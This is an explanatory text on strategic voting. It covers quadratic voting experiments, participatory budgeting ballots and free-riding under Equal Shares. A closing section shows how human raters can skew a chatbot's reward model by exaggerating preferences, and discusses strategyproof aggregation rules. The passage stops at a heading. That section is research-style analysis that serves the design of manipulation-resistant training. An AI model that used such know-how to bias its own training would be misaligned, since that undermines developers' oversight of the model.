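Weyl estimated how large a secret group must be to do serious harm in a vote with real money. In the worst case, where there is a limit to how strongly anyone can feel and one side is ahead, two people may be enough. When a few people care enormously, as in his Californian example, the group needs three to seven members if they cooperate perfectly and nobody suspects them, and almost 100 if members have to find it worthwhile to keep their promises. It needs roughly a thousand if the rest of the population expects a plot and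 buys more votes in response. These numbers don't carry over directly to free credits, because nobody can spend a fortune on one issue, but outsiders also can't buy more votes in response.

A person with several accounts can collude without relying on anyone else to keep a promise. In one account, 100 credits give 10 votes on an issue. Split evenly across four accounts, they give 5 votes each, or 20 in total. Dividing the same credits among L accounts multiplies the votes by √L. This matters in online communities that give people credits in proportion to the coins they hold, because a holder can easily move coins between accounts. If every account instead receives its own free budget of 100 credits, four accounts give 40 votes instead of 10, the same fourfold advantage as voting four times in an ordinary election.

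Weyl estimates that in a population the size of California's, one extreme person would need one or two dozen false identities to do significant damage if nobody suspected it, and hundreds of thousands if people expected it. The practical safeguard for a free online consultation is to check who is voting. In 2023, a council member in Harlem opened a quadratic poll to a whole district. RadicalxChange, which promotes quadratic voting, ran the poll with the company Secure Internet Voting to verify the votes. RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in New York City* describes the effort as reasonably low.

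### Does it pick out the people who care?

Quadratic voting might improve survey answers even when nobody is trying to sway a decision. People often choose the top of a scale because they give up nothing by doing so and it fits their party's line. Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, tested whether quadratic voting separates these people from those who care enough to act.

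In October 2018, the researchers surveyed 3,551 American adults from a representative panel on ten issues, including gun control, a border wall with Mexico, abortion and the minimum wage. They randomly assigned each person to one of three methods. One group rated how strongly they favoured or opposed each policy on a seven-step scale. A second group answered the same questions and also rated how important each issue was to them personally, from 1 to 5, and the researchers multiplied the two answers. The third group received 100 credits to spend on votes for or against the ten policies at quadratic prices.

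Next came a test of behaviour. All respondents had entered a lottery with 40 prizes of $100, and could promise part of a possible prize to one of four campaign groups, which were for or against gun control or immigration. They could keep whatever they didn't give away. (The researchers later discovered that rules on research funds barred them from making political donations, so the winners received the full $100. The respondents did not know this when they chose.)

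About four months later, 1,569 of the respondents returned for two more tasks. They could comment on two real bills, one about abortion and one about the minimum wage, and the researchers sent the comments to the Senate committees in charge. They could also give lottery money to a political independent, and change the amount after learning that this person had donated to groups that favoured immigration and opposed gun control. Someone who cared more about gun control than immigration might take money back.

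For each method, Cavaillé and colleagues calculated how much behaviour differed between people at opposite ends of the scale. For the letters, they instead compared people with no opinion and people with the strongest opinions on either side. A larger difference means the extreme answers are a better sign of willingness to act. The table shows how much larger the difference was with each method than with the simple scale, in standard deviations of the behaviour.

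| Behaviour | Added by the importance question | Added by quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Donation on gun control | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Donation on immigration | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Length of letter on the minimum wage | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Length of letter on abortion | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Money taken back from the independent, in dollars | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Money taken back, as a share of the gift | 0.38 | 0.98 |

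For gun control, the extra 0.59 is worth about $20 in donations, and the 0.20 from the importance question is worth about $7. For the abortion letter, quadratic voting added about 61 characters and the importance question about 34. On the minimum wage, neither method made a measurable difference. Quadratic voting clearly beat the importance question on the donations combined, but because the later tasks had fewer respondents, Cavaillé and colleagues could not rule out that the two methods were equally good on those tasks.

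These gaps depend partly on how people use each scale. Many respondents chose the strongest support for gun control on the simple scale, but few used the 49 credits needed for 7 votes. The people at the ends of the quadratic scale are therefore a smaller and more committed group. Cavaillé and colleagues also found that random error grew with the differences, so quadratic voting did not make the estimates much more precise.

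The quadratic answers also matched people's circumstances better. On the simple scale, nearly everyone strongly supported equal pay for women and men. With quadratic voting, the share of women rose steadily with the number of votes cast for equal pay, and people who had just had a child or planned to have one cast more votes for parental leave. People with the most to gain from a policy presumably care more about it, so this is some evidence that the votes measure how much people care.

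Quadratic voting took longer than the simple scale and required a 90-second training video. About 6% of respondents dropped out, compared with 1% for the other methods, though Cavaillé and colleagues found no sign that party or ideology predicted who left. They point out that their experiment cannot separate the effect of the quadratic price from that of the fixed budget, so a fixed budget of ordinary points might have done as well.

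No decision depended on the answers, so respondents had nothing to gain by exaggerating. The experiment is good evidence that quadratic voting helps identify people who care when respondents answer more or less sincerely, but it didn't test whether the method still works when people want to change the result. It also suggests that when nothing is at stake, simply asking people how important an issue is to them may be worthwhile, since this brought some improvement without the training video or the higher dropout.

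### Four Californian propositions

Casella and Sanchez ran a study that was closer to a real vote. In May 2016, they recruited 647 Californians online to vote on four proposals that campaigners were preparing for that November's ballot. These were about bilingual teaching, reporting undocumented immigrants to federal authorities, teachers' job security, and public votes on large infrastructure projects. Respondents first voted for or against each proposal and divided 100 points among the four to show how important each one was. Casella and Sanchez used these points as the measure of true importance.

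They then assigned respondents at random to a simple form of storable votes or a simple form of quadratic voting. With storable votes, each person had one bonus vote to add to one of the four proposals. With quadratic voting, each person chose one of four sets of coloured votes:

| Colour | Number of votes | Weight of each vote | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Green | 3 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
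| Yellow | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Red | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Voters who concentrate on fewer proposals get more weight per vote but less total weight, as they would under a quadratic price. Casella and Sanchez promised $250 to an organisation working for each proposal that passed, so the votes had a small real consequence.

Of the 313 people in the quadratic group with usable answers, 40% chose the single red vote and fewer than 10% chose the four blue votes. Given the points they had assigned, only 24% should have chosen red if they thought a vote was equally likely to matter on every proposal. For someone who divides the points 50, 20, 20 and 10, a red vote on the first proposal is worth 2 × 50 = 100, while three green votes are worth 1.2 × (50 + 20 + 20) = 108.

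Too many red votes have the same effect as exaggeration, because they make people's first priority look more important than it is compared with their others. But they are weak evidence that people voted strategically. A person who expected one proposal to be unusually close would have good reason to choose red, and the immigration proposal, which was the closest, did attract the most red votes. But it also received the most importance points, so sincere voters would have favoured it for their red votes too. Casella and Sanchez describe the excess of red votes as a bias towards fewer, heavier votes.

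Another detail suggests that few respondents were voting strategically. At the end of the survey, Casella and Sanchez showed them the results of an earlier poll on the proposals and let them change their answers, but very few did. In Kube and Puppe's experiment, seeing other people's ballots made manipulation common, but there a single voter could see exactly how to change the result and earn more. The California respondents saw a poll of 94 people and had no money of their own at stake.

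In the storable-votes group, 74% put the bonus vote on the proposal they had given the most points. In both groups, all four proposals had the same result as under majority rule, though the immigration proposal nearly passed in the quadratic group, losing by 124.6 to 124.4.

Four results are too few to compare voting systems, so Casella and Sanchez simulated 10,000 electorates for each group by drawing respondents at random, with repetition. They looked for minority victories, in which the side with fewer supporters wins because its members cast more or heavier votes. They also calculated how much of the possible benefit each system achieved, from 0% for random decisions to 100% for always choosing the side with more importance points. The table gives the results when people vote as the respondents actually did.

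| | Storable votes | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one minority victory | 35% | 35% |
| Share of possible benefit under majority rule | 72% | 95% |
| Share of possible benefit under the new system | 80% | 98% |
| Share of the remaining benefit that the new system recovered | 29% | 64% |
| Simulations with a minority victory in which total benefit fell | 28% | 36% |

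The two groups had slightly different preferences, and in the quadratic group majority rule already fell only five percentage points short of the maximum total benefit. Quadratic voting recovered most of that gap. Both systems raised total benefit on average, but the differences in the averages were not statistically significant. In more than a third of the cases where minorities won at least one proposal under quadratic voting, total benefit was lower than under majority rule.

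Some of this harm came from the way people voted. If respondents had chosen the colours that theory recommends, total benefit would have fallen in only 14% of the simulations with a minority victory. Casella and Sanchez also tested a version in which everyone casts one ordinary vote on each proposal as well as the coloured votes. Minority victories then occurred in 22% of simulations instead of 35%, and total benefit fell in 17% of those simulations instead of 36%. The system also recovered 81% of the remaining benefit instead of 64%. An organiser who expects people to concentrate their votes too heavily could therefore limit the harm by combining quadratic votes with ordinary ones.

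The 100 points are a weak standard for judging these results. Respondents had no financial reason to divide them honestly, and because everyone had the same number of points, we cannot tell from the simulations whether a winning minority cared more in absolute terms.

### Five years in the Colorado legislature

Colorado legislators have used quadratic voting, though not to pass laws. Every year, Democrats in the state's House of Representatives must decide which spending bills to support with a limited budget. In 2018, before they used quadratic voting, each member cast one vote for each of 15 bills. According to RadicalxChange's *Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature*, Representative Chris Hansen said that this produced a "big blob" of bills with similar totals.

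In 2019, Colorado's 41 House Democrats each received 100 tokens to spend on 107 bills, and the tokens needed for a bill equalled the square of the votes cast for it. Hansen told The Colorado Sun that some of his colleagues had to remind themselves what a square was. BloombergQuint's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive* reports that nobody spent all their tokens on a single bill and that many members spread their votes thinly across a large number of bills. A bill on equal pay for women came first by a wide margin, and Hansen saw a clear separation between the favourites and the rest.

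The lawmakers behaved very differently from the Californians, 40% of whom put everything on one proposal. The design of the ballot probably explains much of the difference. A Colorado member could buy 100 separate votes or 10 votes on one bill, so putting everything on one bill meant giving up 90% of the votes they could have cast, compared with half in California.

Nobody knows the members' true priorities, so the clear ranking does not prove that they reported them honestly. A strategic member would have left the obviously popular bills to others and spent tokens on doubtful ones, as Ana did with her points. The equal-pay bill's wide lead suggests that few members did this, assuming they knew how popular it was. They may have had no strong reason to, because the results were advisory and leaders sometimes overrode them.

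Other groups took up the method. According to RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in Colorado*, working groups from several state agencies started in 2020 with a practice vote on sports teams, then debated proposals and voted on their priorities. A task force on mental health and addiction considered 19 proposals and found strong support for creating a new agency, which the governor endorsed. In other cases the governor's office did not adopt the results, which disappointed some participants. Senate Democrats joined the legislature's polls in 2021, and Senate Republicans joined in 2022. These accounts come from the organisation that designed the process and the software, and they describe how useful the rankings were to leaders rather than how individual members spent their credits.

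The polls were anonymous, which led to a lawsuit. In *Public Trust Institute v. Colorado General Assembly* (2024), a Denver District Court judge found that the practice broke the state's open-meetings law. KUNC's *Judge orders Colorado lawmakers to stop using secret ballot system* (2024) reports that lawmakers had argued the polls did not determine the fate of bills. The ruling did not ban quadratic voting. The judge let lawmakers decide how to comply if they kept using it, according to the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Lawmakers' use of anonymous 'quadratic voting' system violates Colorado's open meetings law*. If lawmakers complied by publishing each member's votes, members who traded votes could check that the others had kept their word.

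## What has participatory budgeting shown about strategic voters?

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget. The Brazilian city of Porto Alegre began the practice in 1988, and hundreds of cities now use it. The votes often decide which projects a city builds, so residents have more to gain from misreporting what they want than the Colorado legislators did in their advisory polls. Researchers have collected ballots from hundreds of these elections but have found almost no direct evidence of strategic voting. They have learned much more about how ballot design changes the result when people vote honestly.

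In a typical programme, the city lists projects with their costs, residents vote, and the city funds the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. Researchers call this the greedy rule. *Rank, Pack, or Approve* (Gelauff and Goel, 2024) describes four kinds of ballot available on a Stanford University online platform that has hosted more than 150 such votes. Each ballot collects different information about importance and gives a strategic voter a different opportunity to manipulate the result.

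| Ballot | What the voter does | Information about importance | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-approval | Approves up to k projects | Which projects are among the voter's top k, but not their order | Leaving out safe or hopeless favourites to support projects in a close contest |
| Knapsack | Chooses projects whose total cost fits the city's budget | Which projects are worth their cost to the voter | Replacing a hopeless favourite with a project that has a chance |
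| Ranking | Puts the top k projects in order | The order of priorities, but not the gaps between them | Ranking a strong rival too low |
| Points | Divides a fixed number of points among projects | How much more one project matters than another | Moving points from safe projects to close ones |

Like any fixed budget of points, none of these ballots shows whether one voter cares more than another.

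Suppose a city has $400,000 to spend and lets each resident approve two projects. A playground costs $200,000 and already has 100 votes. Trees, benches, bike racks and street lights cost $100,000 each and have 50 votes each, and the city breaks ties by lot. Ana cares most about the playground, but would also like the trees and the benches. If she approves the playground and the trees, both win, and the benches have a one-in-three chance of getting the last $100,000. If she approves the trees and the benches instead, all three of her projects win, but her ballot suggests that she doesn't want the playground, her highest priority.

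With a knapsack ballot, Ana could choose projects worth up to $400,000. That would cover all three, so she would have no reason to leave out the playground.

### When knapsack voting is strategyproof

Goel, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2020), in *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting*, proved that knapsack voting is strategyproof if the city can fund any part of a project and a voter's dissatisfaction depends only on how many dollars go somewhere other than where she wanted them.

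The city counts the votes dollar by dollar. Suppose it has $10 for three projects, and three voters want to divide it as (4, 5, 1), (3, 5, 2) and (0, 0, 10). Two voters support each of the first three dollars for the first project, but only one supports the fourth. The city funds the ten dollars with the most support, so it divides the money as (3, 5, 2). If the first voter exaggerates by asking for (5, 5, 0), the result stays the same.

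The proof starts with a false ballot that includes a dollar the voter doesn't want and omits one she does. Swapping them changes at most one dollar of the result. The unwanted dollar may drop out, which doesn't hurt her, or the wanted dollar may come in, which is worth at least as much to her as whatever it replaces. She can repeat such swaps until her ballot is honest, and none of them leaves her worse off.

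The assumption about dissatisfaction is a serious limitation here because it rules out differences in importance between projects. If a voter's ideal budget gives $5 to a library and $5 to a park, she must be equally unhappy to lose a dollar from either. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to voters who would much rather keep the library.

Goel and colleagues proved a weaker result for voters who value some projects more than others. Such a voter never needs to drop a project that would win without her vote in favour of one that gives her less benefit per dollar. Ana can therefore safely keep the playground on her knapsack ballot, though she may still gain by dropping a favourite that has no chance of winning.

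Groups of voters can gain by coordinating dishonest votes, even under the original assumptions. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, a city has $2 to spend. Two voters want both dollars to go to project a, a third wants one dollar each for b and c, and a fourth wants one each for d and e. If everyone votes honestly, a gets both dollars. If the third and fourth voters agree to support b and d, those projects tie with a and win under the example's tie-breaking order. The third and fourth voters then each get one project they wanted instead of none.

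### Cheaper projects without strategy

Goel and colleagues compared the two ballots in real elections in Boston, Cambridge and two New York City districts in 2015. Residents first cast an official k-approval ballot, and some then filled in a knapsack ballot for research. The projects that won under k-approval were more expensive:

| Election | Average cost of a winning project, k-approval | Average cost of a winning project, knapsack |
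|---|---|---|
| Boston | 27% of the budget | 18% |
| Cambridge | 15% | 10% |
| New York, District 5 | 18% | 14% |
| New York, District 8 | 20% | 12% |

Goel and colleagues also asked some voters in Boston and Cambridge which of two projects would bring the community more benefit per dollar. The researchers scored the results of the knapsack and k-approval ballots by the share of these answers that agreed with each result minus the share that disagreed. In Cambridge, the knapsack result scored 0.40 and the k-approval result 0.30. In Boston, the scores were 0.26 and 0.20, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Voters in Vallejo, California, answered only these paired questions, so that election can't be used to compare the two ballots.

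Gelauff and Goel's later work suggests that the difference in cost has a simpler explanation than strategic voting, for instance by people who overstated their support for grand projects when they didn't have to stay within a budget. They examined 17 elections in which the same people filled in both kinds of ballot. In 13, people chose significantly more expensive projects on average with k-approval, and in two they chose significantly cheaper ones. But the most expensive project on each person's ballot cost significantly more with k-approval in only five elections, significantly less in five, and about the same in seven.

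People with a knapsack ballot apparently choose the big projects they want and then have only enough money left for a cheap one. Gelauff and Goel checked this using ranking ballots from 31 elections. They used each voter's ranking to work out which four projects the voter would approve and which ones the voter would fit into a knapsack. In 23 elections, voters whose approval ballot had the higher average project cost outnumbered those whose knapsack ballot did, and the reverse was true in two. Strategy can't explain this difference, because both ballots came from the same ranking.

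An analyst who compared only the winning projects could therefore mistake the effect of the ballot format for a change in what people want, or in how honestly they say it. The same caution applies to an AI system trained on past votes, because voters' apparent priorities depend partly on that format.

Boston also used knapsack voting as an official ballot in 2016, in a vote for people aged 12 to 25. About a tenth of the roughly 4,000 voters cast knapsack votes online, while the rest ranked their top four projects on paper by value for money. The organisers converted these rankings into knapsack votes, and both groups chose the same winners. This suggests that a city can use a simpler paper ballot, but it isn't evidence that either group voted honestly.

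### How people judge budgets that aren't their ideal

Researchers can test, without observing any manipulation, whether people judge budgets the way the knapsack proof assumes. Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, asked members of an Israeli survey panel how they would divide a national or city budget, then showed them pairs of other divisions and had them choose one from each. Someone whose ideal was (50, 30, 20) might have to choose between (41, 30, 29) and (43, 40, 17). If only the number of misplaced units matters, this person should prefer the first, because its differences from the ideal add up to 18, while the second's add up to 20.

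Most people did not follow this rule, or any of the four other formulas that Amster and colleagues tested. In one poll, they kept the sizes of the changes the same but moved them to different issues. If all issues matter equally, this should make no difference, but only 8 of 73 people answered consistently throughout. In another poll, they turned increases into cuts and cuts into increases, and only 3 of 61 people were fully consistent.

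Careless answers might account for some of this inconsistency, but a smaller poll suggests that people care more about some issues than others. It included 31 people whose ideal budgets gave the same amount to two issues. A person with an ideal of (40, 30, 30) might choose between (40, 15, 45) and (40, 45, 15). Someone who cared equally about the last two issues would have no reason to prefer either budget, yet 13 of the 31 favoured the same issue in every question. So two people can submit the same ideal budget and still disagree about which cut would be worse.

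Amster and colleagues found much more support for a weaker assumption, that people prefer a budget that is closer to their ideal on at least one issue and no further from it on any other. In the poll that tested this, 79 of 87 people chose such a budget at least 90% of the time. With two projects and an odd number of voters, this assumption is enough to make the median rule strategyproof.

The choices were hypothetical, so they don't show how anyone would vote. But the knapsack proof does not apply to most of the people Amster and colleagues polled, and some of them could gain from a dishonest ballot.

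### Hiding support for a sure winner

*Streamlining Equal Shares* (2025) explains that under the greedy rule, 51% of voters can take the entire budget if they support enough projects, leaving the other 49% with nothing. Several European towns, including Aarau in Switzerland and Wieliczka and Świecie in Poland, have therefore tried the Method of Equal Shares, which limits how much of the budget any group controls.

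The method gives each voter an equal part of the budget. A project can win only if its supporters can pay for it from what they have left. Under the definition in *Proportionality Degree in Participatory Budgeting* (2026), supporters share the cost equally, except that anyone who can't afford a full share pays everything they have left. In the simplest version, projects with the lowest cost per supporter go first.

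A voter can gain by pretending not to want a project that will win anyway, because supporters of a winning project pay for it. Suppose ten residents have $100,000 to spend, or $10,000 each. All ten want a playground that costs $40,000. Five of them also want a garden for $30,000, while Ana and the other four want a skate park for $32,000.

| Ballots | Playground | Garden | Skate park |
|---|---|---|---|
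| All ten are honest | Wins, with ten people paying $4,000 each | Wins, because its supporters have exactly $30,000 left | Loses, because its supporters also have $30,000 left |
| Ana hides her support for the playground | Wins, with nine people paying $4,444 each | Loses, because its supporters have only $27,778 left | Wins, because its supporters have $32,222 left |
| All five skate park supporters hide their support for the playground | Loses, because its five remaining supporters have only $20,000 left after paying for the garden | Wins | Wins |

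Ana gets both projects she wants by understating, rather than exaggerating, her support for the playground, and the garden's supporters lose out. If the other four skate park supporters copy her, the playground loses, even though all ten residents want it.

The method often leaves money unspent. In real elections, it allocates only 45% of the budget on average, according to *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024). Cities therefore add a procedure for spending the rest, such as raising each voter's share of the budget slightly and recalculating until the winning projects would exceed the budget. This would not change any result in the table, because the three projects together cost $102,000.

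Economists call this kind of manipulation free-riding. Lackner, Maly and Nardi studied it in *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* (2023), which looks at groups that choose one option on each of several issues. They considered two broad families of rules, most of which give more weight to people who have lost on other issues. A voter can sometimes gain by free-riding under every rule in these families except the utilitarian one, which decides each issue separately.

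Lackner and colleagues found that free-riding can backfire when a group decides issues one after another, because a voter who pretends to have lost on one issue can end up with worse results on later ones. Predicting whether free-riding will help can require knowing everyone's preferences on every issue, and even then the calculation is hard for a computer. In their simulations, free-riding helped the voter more often than it hurt, but the risk of harm was substantial.

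Lackner and colleagues did not study Equal Shares, and their simulations don't show how often voters in a particular city would gain by hiding support. Under Equal Shares, a resident who leaves out a favourite project because it looks certain to win may help to defeat it. This risk may be considerable, because popular projects are less safe than under the greedy rule. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?* (2024) compares the two rules on ballots from 811 elections and finds that Equal Shares tends to reject some of the four most popular projects that the greedy rule would fund.

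The ballots come from Pabulib, a public library of election data that Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues (2023) describe in *Participatory Budgeting*. With these ballots, researchers could remove one approved project at a time and count how often the voter would have done better. If the original ballots were honest, this would measure the opportunity to free-ride, but not how many people would notice it or take it. Faliszewski and colleagues used the data to show that Equal Shares would produce considerably fairer results than the greedy rule. The comparison assumes that people would vote the same way under both rules, although a strategic voter might not.

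The greedy rule also gives people who propose projects a reason to act strategically. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) points out that a higher cost does little to reduce a project's chances, so proposers may inflate costs or bundle several ideas into one project. Equal Shares discourages this because a higher cost makes a project harder for its supporters to afford. But a city that switches to Equal Shares may give voters a new reason to hide their support.

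### Points and quadratic ballots in use

Ballots that ask voters to divide points among projects collect more information about how much each project matters to them than other ballots do, but cities have used them less. Gelauff and Goel wrote in 2024 that the points ballot on the Stanford platform was mainly a research tool and was not in active use in elections.

Wellings, Banaie Heravan and colleagues (2023), in *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting*, added points and quadratic ballots to a version of that platform. They asked 27 students in Switzerland to try ranking projects and dividing points among projects, and 75% preferred dividing points. On average, the students rated the points ballot 7.6 out of 10 for letting them express their preferences, compared with 6.1 for ranking, though with so few students the difference could easily be due to chance. When asked in general terms,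 the students leaned towards a simple but less accurate method over a complex but more accurate one.

The students did not try the quadratic ballot. Wellings and colleagues measured whether people liked the points ballot and could use it, and the students' answers had no consequences, so the study doesn't show whether people would divide points honestly in a real vote.

Aarau then used the points ballot in a real participatory budget and chose projects with Equal Shares, which funded 17 projects, ten more than the greedy rule would have. In principle, residents could gain by giving few points to a project they expected to win, because they could use those points elsewhere and avoid paying for the project out of their part of the budget. We can't tell from the number of winning projects whether anyone did this.

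### Turnout and honesty in the field

A rule that discourages exaggeration might also discourage people from voting. This was the main question in Puppe and Rollmann's field experiment, in which students in Karlsruhe divided donations between a bicycle workshop and a garden. Under the mean rule, any vote that differs from the average of the others changes the result, whereas under the median rule only the one or two people in the middle can be pivotal. Puppe and Rollmann therefore expected more students to vote under the mean rule.

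Turnout was 29.0% under the mean rule and 25.9% under the median, a difference that could be due to chance. Voters under the two rules had similar beliefs about how much influence they had, although a vote changed the division by an average of 7.90 euros under the median rule and 4.48 under the mean. Most voters under both rules overestimated their influence.

The experiment had only 15 groups per rule, so it could have missed a modest effect on turnout. But it gives an organiser no strong reason to choose the mean rule, which rewards exaggeration, in the hope of attracting more voters.

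Of these field studies, it also comes closest to showing strategic voting directly. Five mean-rule voters said they had not voted for their true preference. Puppe and Rollmann calculated the best vote for each of them, given what that student expected the others to do. Two had chosen exactly the best vote and two had come close.

None of the studies of city elections identifies any resident who voted strategically. In a city election, unlike in a laboratory, the ballot is usually the only record of what a person wanted. If Ana wants the playground but leaves it off her ballot, her vote looks the same as one from a resident who doesn't want a playground.

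Gelauff and Goel's paired ballots offer a partial check, because only the official ballot counted. In most elections, the typical voter's official ballot had at least as much in common with her own research ballot as with anyone else's. We would expect this from honest voters, but a strategic voter could produce the same pattern by repeating her official choices on the research ballot a few minutes later.

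Asking people about their motives helps only if they have a clear idea of their true preference. One student in Karlsruhe said his true preference was an equal split, because he saw no reason why one project would be better for the community than the other. But he voted to give the workshop 80 of the 100 euros because he would probably never use the garden. Puppe and Rollmann counted this as an untruthful vote, but it may have been an honest statement of what he wanted for himself. Another student, voting under the median rule, misreported a preference by giving the workshop very little so that the garden's supporters would have more influence on the result. Nobody could have learned from the ballot alone that this student was trying to help other people.

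## Can a model trained on human feedback be swayed by exaggerated feedback?

Most chatbots learn partly from people who compare pairs of answers. In theory, someone can shift a chatbot towards their own preferences by answering as if they cared more than they do. The size of the shift depends on how the developer combines the comparisons. Researchers have proposed several rules that limit this effect, but each has a drawback, usually that it discards information about how much people care.

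### How comparisons become a reward model

Developers call the usual method reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters first pick the better answer in each pair. The developer then fits a reward model, which gives every answer a score, so that the scores predict the raters' choices as well as possible. Finally, the developer adjusts the chatbot until it tends to produce high-scoring answers.

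The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the chance that a rater picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Theorists often assume that a score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, such as accuracy and politeness, much like the American organ-allocation score. A rater's weights then reflect how much they care about each feature.

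Feedback can reflect how much raters care about something even if nobody asks them. A rater who picks the more polite answer in 73% of similar comparisons appears to value politeness at 1, and a rater who picks it in 95% appears to value it at 3. Someone with a mild preference can therefore appear to care three times as much by choosing the polite answer nearly every time.

Raters also gain influence by supplying more comparisons. If ten raters supply 100 comparisons each and the developer pools them, each rater has a tenth of the influence. If one rater supplies 500 instead, that rater's share rises to 36%.

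Some developers also ask raters directly how strongly they prefer one answer to another. When Meta trained Llama 2, a language model it released in 2023, raters said whether the better answer was significantly, moderately or slightly better. Meta trained the reward model to score the two answers further apart when the rater had reported a stronger preference. A rater can exaggerate on this scale as easily as on a rating form.

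Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) proved in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that raters always gain by exaggerating their consistency in a simple version of the pooled method. In their model, raters' choices vary randomly as Bradley–Terry describes, and each rater supplies a fixed share of the comparisons. The chatbot then benefits each person, on average, as much as if it drew a rater at random for every question and copied that rater's choice. Suppose a rater who supplies a tenth of the comparisons on a question would honestly pick A 73% of the time. The more often she picks A instead, the more likely the chatbot is to give answer A, with a maximum increase of 2.7 percentage points if she always picks it.

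The incentive disappears if raters always pick the answer they prefer, however slight the preference, because they then have no room to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the pooled method is strategyproof in that case, but their proof assumes that the chatbot varies its answers in line with the scores. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that if the developer instead trains the chatbot to always give the highest-scoring answer, the method picks the winner under the Borda rule. In Kube and Puppe's study, about half of the voters who could see the other ballots manipulated that rule.

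### How much damage one rater can do

A developer can also estimate each rater's weights separately and then combine them. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues study such methods in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In their model, k people each compare n pairs of answers, and the developer wants to maximize the chatbot's average benefit to them. A strategic rater answers every question as someone with different weights would.

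Suppose the council is training a chatbot to draft street plans. Ana cares only about bus speed and Ben only about parking, and each gives their concern a weight of 1. Plan A scores 0.5 on both, while plan B scores 0.75 on bus speed and 0 on parking. If Ana and Ben are honest, plan A has a total benefit of 1 and plan B has 0.75, so the chatbot learns to draft plans like A. If Ana answers as if bus speed had a weight of 3, the totals become 2 and 2.25, so the chatbot learns to draft plans like B. Ana's true benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and Ben's falls from 0.5 to 0.

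In Kleine Buening and colleagues' version of this example, Ana doesn't change her weight on bus speed but pretends to dislike parking, which has the same effect. They show that this lie also works on a method designed to protect whoever benefits least. Suppose Ben gives both features a weight of one half. Plan A is then worth 0.5 to each person, and the method chooses it. If Ana pretends to dislike parking, plan A appears to be worth nothing to her, so the method switches to plan B to protect her.

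Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that one strategic rater can destroy nearly all the benefit. To put numbers on their example, suppose that ten raters give accuracy a weight of 1 and care about nothing else. An eleventh cares only about seeing his company's name, also with a weight of 1. There are two possible answers:

| Feature | Accurate answer | Emoji answer | Who cares about it |
|---|---|---|---|
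| Accuracy | 0.9999 | 0 | Ten raters |
| Company's name | 0 | 0.01 | The eleventh rater |
| Emoji | 0 | 0.99995 | Nobody |

The eleventh rater answers as if he gave emoji a weight of 10 and cared about nothing else. The reported total is then 9.9995 for the emoji answer and 9.999 for the accurate one, so the chatbot learns to give the emoji answer. The true total falls from about 10 to 0.01, and he gains only 0.01.

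This is a worst case, and it works only because the method lets one person claim ten times as much weight as anyone else. If each person's weight were limited to 1, his lie would give the emoji answer a total of about 1, far too little to win.

### What it costs to make honesty the best strategy

A developer could look for a training method under which raters never gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any such method will, in some cases, achieve no more than about 1/k of the best possible total benefit, where k is the number of raters. Their proof treats each possible answer as a candidate in an election. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the method must then either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed answers.

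Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite style, worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and all ten value a plain style at 0.99. The plain style would give a total benefit of 9.9, but a method that follows one rater achieves only 1. Choosing that rater at random doesn't help, because each favourite benefits only one rater. A method limited to two fixed styles might include the plain one, but with many styles on offer it usually wouldn't.

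Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by making further assumptions. Their algorithm, the pessimistic median, first estimates each rater's weights and the margin of error around them. For each feature, it then takes the median of the raters' weights instead of the average. Because the weights are uncertain, this gives a range of possible medians. The algorithm scores each possible chatbot behaviour using the least favourable medians in the range, then picks the behaviour with the highest score.

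The main assumption is that the chatbot can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. If so, it should maximize every feature with a positive median weight and minimize every feature with a negative one. Because only the sign of the median matters, a rater who likes politeness gains nothing by reporting a weight of 10 instead of 1, and pretending to dislike politeness could only push the median the wrong way.

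If raters could state their weights directly, the algorithm would be exactly strategyproof. Because it has to estimate the weights from comparisons, a rater can sometimes gain a little by lying. The limit on that gain is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater, so quadrupling n halves the limit. The limit is higher if the comparisons leave out some of the ways the chatbot could behave.

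Any exaggeration that remains is harmless under these assumptions. A strategic rater keeps the true sign of each weight, and inflating its size only makes estimation error less likely to flip the sign. But the algorithm needs a lot of data. The bound on how far its result falls short of the best possible one includes a term proportional to k/√n, so if the number of raters doubles, each must supply four times as many comparisons to keep that term the same.

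The pessimistic median is in effect a majority vote on each feature. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that its results approach the best possible ones as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow, but their proof relies on the median being close to the average in a large group. This holds if preferences are spread symmetrically around the average, but not if a minority cares much more than the majority. If 60% of raters give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it 3, the average is 0.6 but the median is −1, however many raters take part, so the algorithm would minimise the feature even though it does more good than harm.

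Features also often conflict. In the street-plan example, faster buses mean less parking, so the chatbot can't set the two separately. The relative sizes of the weights then matter again, and people can gain by exaggerating even under a median.

### Giving everyone the same total weight

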